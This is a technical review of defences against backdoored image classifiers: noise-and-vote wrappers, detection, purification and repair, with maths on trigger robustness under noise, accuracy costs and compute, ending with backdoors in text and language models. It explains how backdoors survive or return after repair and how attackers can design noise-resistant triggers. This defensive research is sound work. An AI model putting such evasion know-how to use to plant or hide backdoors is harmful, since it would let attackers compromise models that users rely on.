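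Purifiers can stop some of the attacks that defeat repair. Blend survived all three repairs, but in Miah and Bi's tests its success rate was 6% after SampDetox and 2% after Lite-BD. Simple fine-tuning usually removes backdoors triggered by patches like the 6-by-6 one that got past SampDetox. Someone with the model's weights and a suitable denoiser could use repair and purification together, although both purifiers and two of the three repairs had trouble with faint stripes.

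### Damage to single classes, and relapse

A repair may still harm a model even if it passes the two usual tests, attack success rate and overall clean accuracy. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, repaired a model with 100 classes and reduced the attack success rate to 0.05%, while overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points. Yet in each of three runs, some class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy. If one of C equally common classes loses δ points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C, which here is about a quarter of a point, so gains in other classes can easily offset the loss.

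Earlier work had found that unlearning a backdoor can reduce accuracy especially on the attacker's target class. Song and colleagues found large accuracy losses in other classes too, and the classes affected changed from one repair to the next. The owner of a traffic-sign model should therefore test each sign separately after a repair. Majority voting over noisy copies needs the same test, since average accuracy could hide a failure on one sign that noise makes unreadable.

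Repairs may also suppress a backdoor without erasing it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained repaired models on data that included a few poisoned images. The backdoor quickly returned after every ordinary repair method they tried, but the same retraining did not create one in models that had never had a backdoor. The one repair that held used the real trigger with correct labels, and defenders don't normally have the trigger. They traced the difference between this repair and the others to how far each moves the weights. Most methods leave the weights close to those of the backdoored model, so a little training restores the backdoor.

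Backdoors can also return after repair in models that handle both pictures and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that fine-pruned models regained a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a new repair that removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses.

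How much this matters depends on whether the owner trains the model again after repairing it. If not, an attacker has no chance to retrain it, although Min and colleagues also revived some backdoors by altering only the inputs. Many owners keep training a downloaded model on data from elsewhere, and for them there is a practical risk that the backdoor could return. That risk is hardly an argument for voting, though, because the voting wrapper leaves the whole backdoor in place and anyone who bypasses the wrapper gets the attacker's model.

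### The four approaches side by side

No shared benchmark is known to include the 2020 wrapper. None of the 32 defences in BackdoorBench is a noise-and-vote wrapper. Yang and colleagues tested single noisy copies without a vote, and Miah and Bi compared Lite-BD only with other purifiers. The wrapper's results come from tests with very small triggers, so they cannot be ranked against the figures above. The approaches can still be compared by what they require and how they fail.

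| | Voting | Detection | Purification | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | None | None for STRIP and SCALE-UP; needed for IBD-PSC | None for SampDetox and Lite-BD; needed for Februus | Full |
| Clean data needed | None to run; images and test models with dummy backdoors to choose the noise | Often a small set, such as 100 images | Many unlabelled images to train the restoring network, unless a suitable one exists | A labelled set, such as 5% of the training data |
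| Model calls per query | One for each noisy copy | 6 for SCALE-UP, 101 for STRIP with 100 blends | 1 for SampDetox, plus up to 140 denoising steps; 2 for Februus | 1 |
| What the user gets back | A label for every input | A label or a refusal | A label for every input | A changed model that labels every input |
| Main failure | Triggers that survive the noise, and images that don't | Triggers that work only on chosen classes, and false alarms | Triggers that the method cannot locate or that the restoring network redraws | Faint triggers over the whole image, hidden damage to single classes, and relapse |

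## Does noise break the trigger before it breaks the image?

Voting relies on noise disabling the trigger while the image is still readable. Detection relies on triggered images keeping their labels under noise more reliably than ordinary images, as some measurements have found. Either can happen, because the effect of noise depends on how a particular model recognises its trigger.

### Two invented backdoors

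A model could measure how strongly the trigger is present in an image by taking a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel would then shift this sum by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ.

A "threshold" backdoor, such as the earlier example with five corner pixels, makes the model return the target class whenever the trigger's strength is above a fixed value. If the strength in a triggered image is 1 above that value, the backdoor fires on a fraction Φ(1/σ) of the noisy copies. Symmetric noise never pushes this fraction below one half, so the vote returns the target class at every noise level.

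A "band" backdoor fires only when the strength is within a distance w of the value it had in training. Too much strength disables it just as too little does. It fires on a share of the copies equal to

2Φ(w/σ) − 1

which falls towards zero as the noise grows. The table compares the two for w = 1.

| σ | Threshold backdoor fires | Band backdoor fires | Share of the other copies the true label needs to beat the band backdoor |
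|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 95% | cannot win |
| 1 | 84% | 68% | cannot win |
| 1.5 | 75% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 69% | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 63% | 26% | 35% |

Under weak noise the two backdoors look almost the same, so finding a trigger stable at σ = 0.5 doesn't show how it behaves under stronger noise. At σ = 2, in the last column, the trigger fails on most copies, but the true label wins the vote only if the model still reads at least 62% of those copies correctly. Noise of that size is twice the range from black to white, and few classifiers could read anything through it. The vote has a better chance against a narrower band, because how often the trigger fires depends only on the ratio w/σ. With w = 0.1, it fires on 38% of copies at σ = 0.2, a level at which handwritten digits may still be readable.

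The result for the threshold backdoor requires symmetric noise, but noise in real images is often lopsided because no pixel can be brighter than white. If the software clips every value to the valid range, noise can only darken a white trigger pixel. Suppose a backdoor adds up five white pixels and fires when the total is above 4.5. At σ = 0.5, it fires on 67% of copies without clipping and 25% with it, so clipping can decide whether the vote has a chance. With the threshold at 2.5, clipping would not be enough. Grosse and colleagues did not clip their noisy images when they measured how stable triggers are, so their results may understate how well a vote can work against white patches.

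### Five bright pixels or 627 faint ones

Gao and colleagues objected in their survey that the wrapper had only been tested on triggers of up to five pixels. But the number of pixels is a poor guide to how much noise a trigger can withstand. Turning five black pixels white moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.24, while changing 627 pixels (80% of a 28-by-28 image) by 0.2 each moves it 5.0.

If the model weights the pixels to match the trigger's pattern, the trigger's strength equals its Euclidean length. With the threshold halfway between a clean image and a triggered one, the five-pixel trigger fires on 87% of noisy copies at σ = 1 and 71% at σ = 2. The faint trigger fires on 99% and 89%, because its small changes add up across hundreds of pixels while the noise in those pixels mostly cancels out.

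The trigger's length also limits how large a change any model can withstand without changing its label. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out a contradiction in the usual assumptions about backdoors. If a model keeps its label under every change up to some length, on both the clean image and the triggered one, then the trigger can't be shorter than that length. Otherwise, adding it wouldn't change the clean image's label. In fact, the trigger must be at least about twice that length, because otherwise the image halfway between the two would need both labels.

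A similar limit holds for random noise and follows from the worst case behind the certified radius. Let a be the true label's vote share on the clean image, b the target class's share on the triggered one, and ℓ the trigger's length. Then

Φ⁻¹(a) + Φ⁻¹(b) ≤ ℓ/σ

For both shares to be 0.9, ℓ must be at least 2.56σ. This is possible up to a noise level of 0.87 with five white pixels and 1.95 with the faint trigger. Above those levels, the share for either the trigger or the ordinary reading of the image must fall below 0.9, though the formula doesn't determine which.

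*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses this limit to detect backdoored models. Noisy copies of an image with and without a short trigger overlap heavily, so if the trigger survives the noise, the target class must also win many votes on clean images. For a trigger of length 0.75 and noise with σ = 0.5, a target class that wins 90% of the votes on triggered images must win at least 41% on clean ones. CBD averages the vote shares over one image from each class and takes the largest average, which should be close to 1/K for a model with K classes and no backdoor. The defender compares this figure with the same figure for a few models without backdoors, which have the same architecture and are trained on a little clean data.

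Xiang and colleagues tested random patterns of length up to 0.75 that fooled the model more than 90% of the time. CBD detected 98% to 100% of the backdoored models on three datasets and 72% on a fourth, and wrongly flagged at most 10% of clean models. The theorem guaranteed detection in 40% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Xiang and colleagues suggest that every attack might eventually be either robust enough to detect or weak enough to disable. For longer triggers, there is still a wide gap between these two conditions. For five white pixels at σ = 0.5, the guaranteed share on clean images is below 0.1%, too small for a defender to notice.

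Real networks often make poor use of a trigger's length. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the common attack that lays a faint Hello Kitty picture over a photograph at 20% strength. On CIFAR-10 this can change each of 3,072 colour values by up to 0.2, which gives a length of up to 11, compared with at most 5.2 for a 3-by-3 patch. Yet when Yang and colleagues applied only the weak noise and denoising of their purifier's first stage, the same kind of overlay succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a patch and 92% for faint stripes. The overlay was long enough to survive far more noise, but the network had apparently learned some fragile detail of it.

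Li and colleagues dispute the finding that only conspicuous triggers resist noise. They argue that a patch barely alters the picture as a whole, so it counts as faint on the usual measure of similarity, but it takes strong noise to disrupt because it completely replaces the pixels it covers. They sort triggers by how much they change the area they cover, and use noise only against those that change it least. The 3-by-3 patch in Yang and colleagues' tests fits this objection badly, since weak noise usually stopped it. Miah and Bi's 6-by-6 patch fits better, since it survived the whole purifier.

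### Raising the noise step by step

In their initial test of ten triggers, Yang and colleagues mixed each of 200 CIFAR-10 images with noise,

mixture = (1 − η)·image + η·noise

and recorded the η at which the label changed. In their example images, slight warping failed at η = 0.072, a patch at 0.075 and stripes at 0.432. Relative to what remained of the picture, the stripes withstood about nine times as much noise as the patch. No single noise level suits both. A level chosen for the patch leaves the stripes working, and one chosen for the stripes wastes a great deal of accuracy if the trigger is a patch.

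They also varied the noise level of the first stage against five attacks with hard-to-see triggers. Raising the noise from the weakest setting to the recommended one cut average attack success from 27.6% to 1.7%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Doubling the noise again lowered accuracy by another eight points with no benefit. For these triggers, there was clearly a range in which noise broke the trigger before it broke the image. But a diffusion model cleaned the images before they reached the classifier, and a voting wrapper doesn't include that step.

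The range looked much worse when Yang and colleagues left out the denoising. Across all ten attacks, single noisy copies cut attack success to between 1% and 16%, so the noise broke most triggers. But accuracy on clean images was only 48% to 59%, and restored accuracy was 17% to 50%. For every attack, the classifier did worse on noisy triggered images than on noisy clean ones. With the Hello Kitty overlay, for example, the attack succeeded only 1.5% of the time, but restored accuracy was 45%, compared with 59% on noisy clean images. A trigger that no longer produces the attacker's label can still push an image towards another wrong label. The purifier in these tests also added more noise wherever it suspected a trigger, which a plain wrapper could not do.

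In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) tested clean German traffic signs and signs with the slight-warping trigger. They measured the share of noisy copies that kept the label the model gave without noise. For clean signs this share fell steadily as the noise grew, but for triggered signs it fell and then rose again. The same trigger on the same model therefore looks fragile or stable depending on the noise level, so their detector tries 16 levels, from a σ of about 0.03 to about 1.7. They explain the fall as noise breaking the trigger while leaving the genuine features intact, which is the effect that voting relies on. Their curve doesn't show whether the copies that left the target class went to the true label.

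### Noise that leads to the target class

The later rise may have the same cause as an effect reported in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020). Erichson and colleagues added increasing noise to images without a trigger and tracked the model's average score for each label. The averages hardly moved in a clean model, but in a backdoored one they drifted towards the target class, which they call a "sink". Weak noise raises and lowers each label's score about equally, so the drift appears only once the noise is strong.

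They turned this into a quick test for backdoored models by counting how many noisy images the model classifies with more than 95% confidence. At σ = 10 on CIFAR-10, a clean network was that confident about 19% of the images, and networks with a 3-by-3 patch backdoor were that confident about roughly 94% to 99.9%. On handwritten digits at σ = 4, the figures were 11% for the clean network and 66% to 97% for the backdoored ones. Pure noise gave nearly the same results, so the test needs no data and takes about a second. The score counts confident answers for any class, so it doesn't directly measure votes for the backdoor's target class.

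The threshold backdoor behaves similarly on clean images. With five trigger pixels and a threshold of 2.5, noise alone sets it off on 29% of clean copies at σ = 2. If the picture is unreadable and the nine other labels split the rest evenly, each gets about 8%, and the vote gives the attacker's label to an image that never had a trigger. A band backdoor would not do this, because strong noise rarely leaves the trigger strength inside the band. The drift therefore suggests that networks trained in the ordinary way on a patch are closer to the threshold kind, although something else may make a real network favour one class. The noise that produced the drift was also far stronger than any sensible wrapper would use, with a standard deviation of 4 to 100, while the patch changed pixel values by only 0.5 to 2.

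Erichson and colleagues also varied the patch's intensity at a fixed noise level. Below a certain intensity, the network failed to learn the trigger and the score dropped too. Above it, the trigger's success rate and the score were both high, but stronger patches didn't always score higher. On digits with the same target class, the score was 66%, 97% and 73% at intensities of 0.5, 1 and 2, even though all three triggers worked at least 99.6% of the time without noise.

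### Tiny triggers may be badly learned ones

The wrapper worked best against triggers of at most five pixels, and the strongest evidence of stability came from triggers that worked almost every time. Grosse and colleagues' experiments suggest how these findings are linked. They trained five Fashion-MNIST networks on a small trigger and five on a larger smiley face, with ten target classes in each network. The small trigger did worse than random guessing in 19 of 50 cases, and the smiley in 2 of 50. They explain that a smaller trigger has fewer features and is harder to learn. Since stability rose with success rate in the remaining cases, noise should also break a tiny trigger more easily if the network has only partly learned it.

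On this reading, Sarkar and colleagues' success on digits and the stability measurements are both sound but describe different backdoors. This is still a guess, since tiny triggers can also reach high success rates, and the wrapper's results may be due as much to digits being easy to read through noise. The backdoors in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* do show band-like behaviour in practice, withstanding tiny numerical changes and then failing quickly. But unlike sticker triggers, they depend on rounding differences between processors.

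### An attacker who expects noise

These experiments mostly used triggers that were not designed to withstand a noisy vote. An attacker who knows about the wrapper can choose a trigger that survives the noise a defender is likely to use. Gao and colleagues say of existing defences in general that an informed attacker can get round them in some cases, and that no single defence stops every kind of backdoor. Xiang and colleagues expect practical triggers to withstand noise, because cameras, weather and simple image processing disturb a picture before it reaches the model.

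The limit on length gives the defender some protection, because a trigger that is short compared with the noise can't reliably survive it without also drawing votes for the attacker's class on clean images, and tests such as CBD can detect those votes. A longer trigger isn't subject to this limit and can still be hard to see. Grosse and colleagues left open whether an attacker could make a trigger succeed without making it stable, which would help it evade a detector but wouldn't help it win a vote.

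### How to settle it for one model

The dispute has no general answer, but a researcher who has both a backdoored model and its trigger could settle it for that pair. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* describes a useful starting point. Its authors applied 15 kinds of image damage at five severities to models with five different backdoors, and plotted attack success on triggered images beside accuracy on clean ones. To judge a vote, the same experiment needs vote shares in place of single damaged copies:

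1. Take several hundred images and make a triggered version of each.
2. At each of many noise levels, classify about 1,000 noisy copies of every image, clean and triggered.
3. For each image, record the vote shares of the true label, the target class and the best of the other labels.
4. Plot, against σ, the percentage of images on which the true label leads, with one curve for clean images and one for triggered ones.

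If both curves are high over some range of σ, noise breaks the trigger before the image, and voting works within that range. If the triggered curve stays near zero until the clean curve collapses, noise breaks the image first, and voting is useless at any setting. Repeating the test with triggers of several sizes and intensities, both with and without clipping, would show how much the result depends on each.

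A customer without the trigger can plot only the clean curve, which shows how much noise the images can tolerate, but not how much the trigger can. It is still worth checking whether one label gains votes on images of every class as the noise increases, because that would reveal Erichson and colleagues' sink. A model that passes this check may still have a backdoor. For example, if a trigger has strength 2.24 and its backdoor fires only within 0.1 of that value, noise of σ = 1 activates the backdoor on fewer than 1% of clean copies.

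## What the vote costs in accuracy and computing time

The wrapper adds noise to every input, and noise that disables a trigger also makes ordinary images harder to classify. Sarkar and colleagues measured this loss on face-recognition models in *FaceHack*. Noise suppressed the backdoors better than the other defences they tried, but they judged the wrapper unsuitable because accuracy on ordinary faces fell too far.

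### Eight face-recognition models

Each of the eight models classified faces of ten people and had a backdoor with a different trigger, four of them photo filters and four natural expressions. For each model, Sarkar and colleagues tried uniform and Gaussian noise at increasing strengths, kept the setting that suppressed the trigger most, and measured accuracy on ordinary faces at that setting. Some entries below are ranges because they trained each model with two amounts of poisoned data.

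| Trigger | Clean accuracy, no noise | Clean accuracy, with noise | "SASR" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup filter | 93% | 71% | 63% |
| Old-age filter | 90–94% | 65% | 25% |
| Young-age filter | 93–94% | 54% | 100% |
| Smile filter | 90–91% | 41% | 26% |
| Natural smile | 94% | 22% | 10% |
| Arched eyebrows | 86–87% | 26% | 20% |
| Narrowed eyes | 94–96% | 26% | 10% |
| Slightly open mouth | 96% | 26% | 20% |

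The paper uses "suppressed attack success rate" (SASR) ambiguously. The caption defines it as the rate at which attacks still work, but for the filters it must mean the share of images that return to their true labels. The young-age trigger worked on at most 95% of images without noise, and the noise that suppressed it best can hardly have raised its success rate to the reported 100%. The figures for the expressions could mean either, but this makes little difference because a model guessing among ten people picks the true label and the target class 10% of the time each.

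The triggered test sets were tiny. Sarkar and colleagues had 10 triggered images for each expression, so 20% means two faces. The filter percentages fit sets of 19 or 20 images. 63% would be 12 out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 84%. The researchers also seem to have chosen the noise using these same images, which would make suppression look better than it is. The clean accuracies for the filters are more reliable because they come from at least 500 test images per model, but those for the expressions come from only 50.

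The measured loss of accuracy is probably exaggerated, because the noise was chosen to suppress the backdoor as strongly as possible and clean accuracy was checked afterwards. A defender would weigh the two and might settle for weaker noise. On the other hand, the noise was calibrated with the real triggers, which a defender wouldn't have.

These results need not contradict Sarkar and colleagues, who introduced the wrapper and claimed that it maintains accuracy when there is no trigger. Their claim was about handwritten digits and small photographs, where the noise had to break only small triggers. But the results do mean that the claim may not hold for other kinds of image.

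### From one noisy copy to a vote

The face results apparently describe single noisy copies, because Sarkar and colleagues stopped before building the vote. Like the fuzzing plots, they give only the true label's average vote share, which does not determine the accuracy of the majority vote.

Suppose the young-age model's 54% is the true label's share of the votes on every image, and one wrong label gets the rest. A vote among 25 copies is right about 66% of the time, a vote among 101 copies 79%, and a vote among 1,001 copies more than 99%. If the wrong votes are instead spread evenly over nine labels, 25 copies are enough to be right almost every time.

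If the model labels every noisy copy correctly for 54% of the images and no copies correctly for the rest, voting leaves accuracy at 54%. Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose the model is always right on copies of 8% of the images. On a copy of any other image, it has just under a 50% chance of being right and otherwise gives the same wrong label each time. Average accuracy on single copies is still 54%, but a large enough vote is right on only 8% of the images. A single-copy accuracy of 54% is therefore compatible with a voted accuracy from 8% to 100%.

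Narrowing this range requires both figures for the same model. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) report them for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a vision transformer and an older type of network called a Wide-ResNet. They used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

| Noise level (σ) | Transformer, one copy | Transformer, vote | Wide-ResNet, one copy | Wide-ResNet, vote |
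|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.9% | 88.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| 0.5 | 71.6% | 77.0% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| 1.0 | 50.8% | 49.5% | 35.8% | 33.2% |

Voting removed about a fifth of the transformer's errors at the two lower noise levels, and fewer of the Wide-ResNet's. At the highest noise level, it made both models slightly less accurate. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counts an image as correct only if the true label gets more than half the votes, whereas the wrapper returns the label with the most votes.

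If the same holds for faces, a vote would have raised the young-age model's 54% by a few points, leaving it far below 93%. The comparison is indirect because the face models had no denoiser, but the conclusion in *FaceHack* probably still holds.

### Classes that disappear under noise

Ordinary training includes few grainy pictures, so a network may not learn to label them well. The noise is also larger than it looks, with a typical length of σ√d for an image with d values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so at σ = 0.25 the noisy copies lie about 14 units from the original. Turning five black pixels white changes 15 of those values and moves the photograph only about 3.9 units.

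Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this distance can eliminate whole classes. Call the set of all images that a model gives a certain label that label's decision region, and suppose the region is a ball of radius R. The image at the centre has the best chance of keeping the label, but its noisy copies lie about σ√d away. Once that distance is well above R, most copies fall outside the ball and the label loses the vote even at the centre. For a model with c classes, the region has vanished by the time

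σ > R√(c/d)

With two classes and R = 1, the region vanishes at a noise level σ of 0.65 if the input has three values, and at 0.14 if it has fifty. Images have far more values, but their regions can be much larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image with d values lies within √d/2 of a uniform grey. A class whose region fits inside that ball cannot win more than half the votes on any image once σ is above 0.71, at any resolution. A region that extends without limit in some directions may shrink without vanishing.

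Mohapatra and colleagues then ran the vote on standard networks that had not been trained on noise and measured accuracy for each class.

| Noise level (σ) | CIFAR-10: worst / median / best class | ImageNet: worst / median / best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% / 91% / 96% | 14% / 78% / 100% |
| 0.12 | 0% / 15% / 100% | 0% / 52% / 96% |
| 0.25 | 0% / 0% / 72% | 0% / 10% / 82% |
| 0.5 | 0% / 0% / 98% | 0% / 0% / 56% |

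At σ = 0.12, about 31 of the 255 brightness steps, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified every image in one class, but about 15% or fewer of the images in each of half the classes. Presumably it gave that one label to almost any noisy image. This looks like the "sink" that Erichson and colleagues found in backdoored networks, but nobody had planted a backdoor in this one. Their clean networks did not drift toward one label, so such a drift may still be a useful sign of a backdoor. A user who sees it should compare the model with a clean one before concluding that it has a backdoor.

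Unless the 2020 networks tolerated noise much better than the network in the table, the wrapper can have maintained accuracy on CIFAR-10 only with noise well below σ = 0.12, which breaks only fragile triggers.

### Training the model on noise

The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared votes at σ = 0.5 with and without this training. Voted accuracy rose from 8.4% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet. (The 8.4% can be lower than guessing because these figures, too, require more than half the votes.)

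Accuracy is uneven across classes. In Mohapatra and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained and tested at σ = 0.12 recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars. At σ = 1.0, the figures were 22% for cats and 68% for ships. Training on 10 or 25 noisy versions of each image at a time, instead of one, slightly narrowed the gap between classes. Training on 50 versions widened it, and at σ = 0.5 accuracy fell to 0% on the worst class and was 87% on the best.

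Noise training is poorly suited to an untrusted model. The wrapper is meant for users who can't train a large network themselves, so they would have to rely on the supplier, who may be the attacker. An attacker could add the same noise to the poisoned images, and the model would then learn to recognise the trigger despite the noise used in the vote.

Users who can retrain the model can try to repair it, as in the first stage of NNoculation. When Sarkar and colleagues applied that stage to their face models, the models with filter triggers had clean accuracies of 61% to 78%, and a natural smile still triggered the backdoor 70% to 90% of the time.

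### Removing the noise from each copy

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier alone and put a denoising network in front of it. Every noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the vote proceeds as usual. (Input purification uses similar denoisers, but typically classifies a single cleaned image.)

Salman and colleagues trained one kind of denoiser through the classifier's own weights, rewarding it when the classifier gave a denoised image the same label as the original. For users who can only send queries, they trained the denoiser in the same way on other, freely available classifiers, then attached it to the one in use. On ImageNet, in the setting for certifying changes of length 0.5, the vote was right on 12% of images without a denoiser, 56% with the query-only version and 60% with the version trained through the classifier's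 weights. A classifier trained on noise reached 70%. They also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services whose models they could not see, and obtained better certificates than without them.

Carlini and colleagues later used much stronger classifiers and a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, without training either further. Sun, Mao and Vechev repeated the test in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) with the same kinds of components. They used fewer copies on CIFAR-10 and the same number on ImageNet. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy on clean images.

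| Dataset and source | No noise | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues | 97.9% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues | – | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | 88.6% | 82.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet, Sun and colleagues | – | – | 74.4% | 56.0% |

In Mohapatra and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.25, accuracy on the median class had fallen to 0% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. At the same noise level, the loss in accuracy is now about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet. It can be smaller still on other tasks. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports that, when noisy images were denoised, the accuracy of a classifier that reads images and text together fell from 100% to 91.9% at σ = 0.5 and 88.6% at σ = 1.0. The starting figure of 100%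 suggests that the test included only inputs the classifier already got right.

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model once per copy. The full process of many small steps was less accurate because it added details that were not in the original picture. A newer procedure that runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy raised the transformer's single-copy accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 50.8% to 54.0%.

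Sun and colleagues found that the best noise level varies widely from image to image, so they trained a second network to choose it. With the ready-made classifier, this gave 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, between the results for the lowest and highest fixed levels, and certified predictions against larger changes than the lowest level can. This method is less promising against backdoors because the second network learns from clean images, which contain no information about how much noise an unknown trigger can withstand.

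Denoising suits an untrusted model better than noise training does, because its query-only version needs only the model's outputs. The denoiser must come from someone other than the supplier, since it is also a trained network and could have a backdoor. Training it through the suspect classifier is risky if some of the training pictures contain the trigger. The classifier gives those pictures the attacker's label, so the training would reward the denoiser for preserving whatever produces that label. Even a denoiser without a backdoor may reproduce a trigger, as the diffusion models apparently did with Miah and Bi's 6-by-6 patch.

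### How common attacks must be

Whether a given loss is acceptable depends on how many inputs carry a trigger. Let q be that fraction, L the clean accuracy that the defence costs, and G the share of triggered inputs whose true labels it restores. If all errors count equally, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

q > L/(L + G)

For the makeup filter, L is 0.22 and G is 0.63, so more than about 26% of all inputs would have to carry the trigger. The threshold is 28% for the young-age filter, 50% for old age, 66% for the smile filter, and between 75% and 88% for the natural expressions.

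These figures assume that every triggered image is misclassified without the defence, but the makeup trigger worked on only 68% of images, even with the larger amount of poisoned data. If the model already gave the other 32% their true labels, the noise improved accuracy on triggered images by only about 31 points. The break-even point then rises to about 41%, a share of triggered inputs that hardly any real system would receive.

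But errors are rarely equal. If a mistake on a triggered input does w times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one, the condition becomes

q > L/(L + wG)

| Harm of a triggered error compared with an ordinary one (w) | Break-even share of triggered inputs, makeup filter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.035% |

If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a triggered error must be about 3,500 times as harmful as an ordinary error for the vote to be worthwhile. The model may also have no backdoor, which lowers q, the probability that an input triggers one. If one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, and attackers use it on one input in a thousand, q is one in 100,000 and the ratio must be about 35,000.

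A ratio of several thousand could be reasonable for a door camera, where an ordinary error makes an employee try again and a triggered one lets an intruder into the building. The camera's owner also cares more about keeping the intruder out than about identifying them correctly, so G should be the fall in the attack success rate, which may be larger than the share of true labels restored. For a car, the ratio is much closer to 1, since misreading a stop sign because of noise is about as dangerous as misreading it because of a sticker.

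The break-even trigger rate depends strongly on the clean loss, L. A vote that restored half the triggered labels and lowered clean accuracy by one point would break even at a trigger rate of 2% with equal weights, and at 0.02% with w = 100. If it didn't lower clean accuracy, it would be worth using at any trigger rate, ignoring computing time. Users can measure L class by class on their own test images before deciding, but they have to guess q, w and G.

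### The cost in model calls

A vote among n copies takes n runs of the model. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes the computation needed for smoothing as prohibitive, at thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, but most of those runs are used to compute the certificate. Carlini and colleagues give 10 copies as an example for the vote and 100,000 for the certified radius. The wrapper issues no certificate, so it needs only enough copies to determine the winning answer.

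Lin and colleagues timed 100,000 copies on several devices, and Sun and colleagues timed 10,000 with a denoiser. The last two columns show these times scaled down in proportion to the number of copies. Small votes would take somewhat longer than the scaled times because they don't keep a graphics processor fully occupied.

| Model and hardware | Measured time | 25 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
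| CIFAR-10 network, data-centre processor (A100) | 9.8 s per 100,000 | 2.5 ms | 0.1 s |
| ImageNet network, same processor | 123.5 s per 100,000 | 31 ms | 1.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 network, small robotics computer (Jetson Orin Nano) | 91.8 s per 100,000 | 23 ms | 0.9 s |
| Compact CIFAR-10 network, Raspberry Pi 4 | 690.9 s per 100,000 | 0.17 s | 6.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 denoiser and classifier, desktop graphics card (RTX 4090) | 14.1 s per 10,000 | 35 ms | 1.4 s |

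The first row is consistent with the few milliseconds measured for the wrapper when the copies ran in parallel. Denoising takes longer. For large ImageNet pictures, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, in batches of 32. A vote among 25 copies would take 38 seconds if each copy takes that long, or 1.5 seconds if the figure is for a whole batch, since all 25 copies fit in one.

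Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. With 25 copies per picture, a service that handles a million pictures a day has to run its model 25 million times, and a customer who pays per query pays 25 times as much. Salman and colleagues limited themselves to 100 copies per picture on the commercial services because of their budget.

Using fewer copies on easy inputs can reduce computing time. *RRISE* (2026) describes this among several ways to produce certificates with less computation. If 80% of inputs have a clear winner after 10 copies and the rest need 1,000, the average is 208 copies per input, of which 200 come from the harder inputs. A user who accepted a less certain answer on those inputs, or passed them to a person, would avoid nearly all the computation.

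Other shortcuts use no noisy copies, which makes them unsuitable here, because voting can correct a triggered image's label only if the model receives copies in which the trigger has failed. Lin and colleagues' own method runs the model once and uses how its output changes near the input to calculate how noise would spread the answers. This takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 9.8, and they report an accuracy of 85.4% at σ = 0.5 without noise training. A vote among real noisy copies was right 8.4% of the time for a network trained without noise, so the calculation can hardly be estimating the same vote. On a triggered image, the calculation would reflect the model's behaviour while the trigger is still working.

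## Text, time series and language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent in text, because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot become slightly brighter or darker. Voting over noisy copies of a sentence therefore needs another kind of random change. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) lists several from earlier work: blanking out words, swapping them for synonyms, and replacing or erasing single characters. It argues for rewriting the text without changing its meaning. If the model returns a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, the rest of the wrapper works as it does for images.

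The choice matters because text triggers vary widely. A rare word is easy to delete or misspell, and a paraphrase will probably drop it. But *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a way to repair backdoored language models, also describes triggers that are a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic. Deleting a few words barely changes any of these, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. Paraphrasing also requires a second language model, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that the defender may have to protect that model too.

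### Dropping words at random

Suppose the defence deletes each word from each replica independently with probability q. A one-word trigger then survives in a share 1 − q of the replicas on average. If the backdoor fires whenever that word is present, the vote can reliably remove its effect only when q is above one half, which means deleting most of the text. If the backdoor needs k words together, all of them survive in a share (1 − q)^k, which drops below one half at a smaller q.

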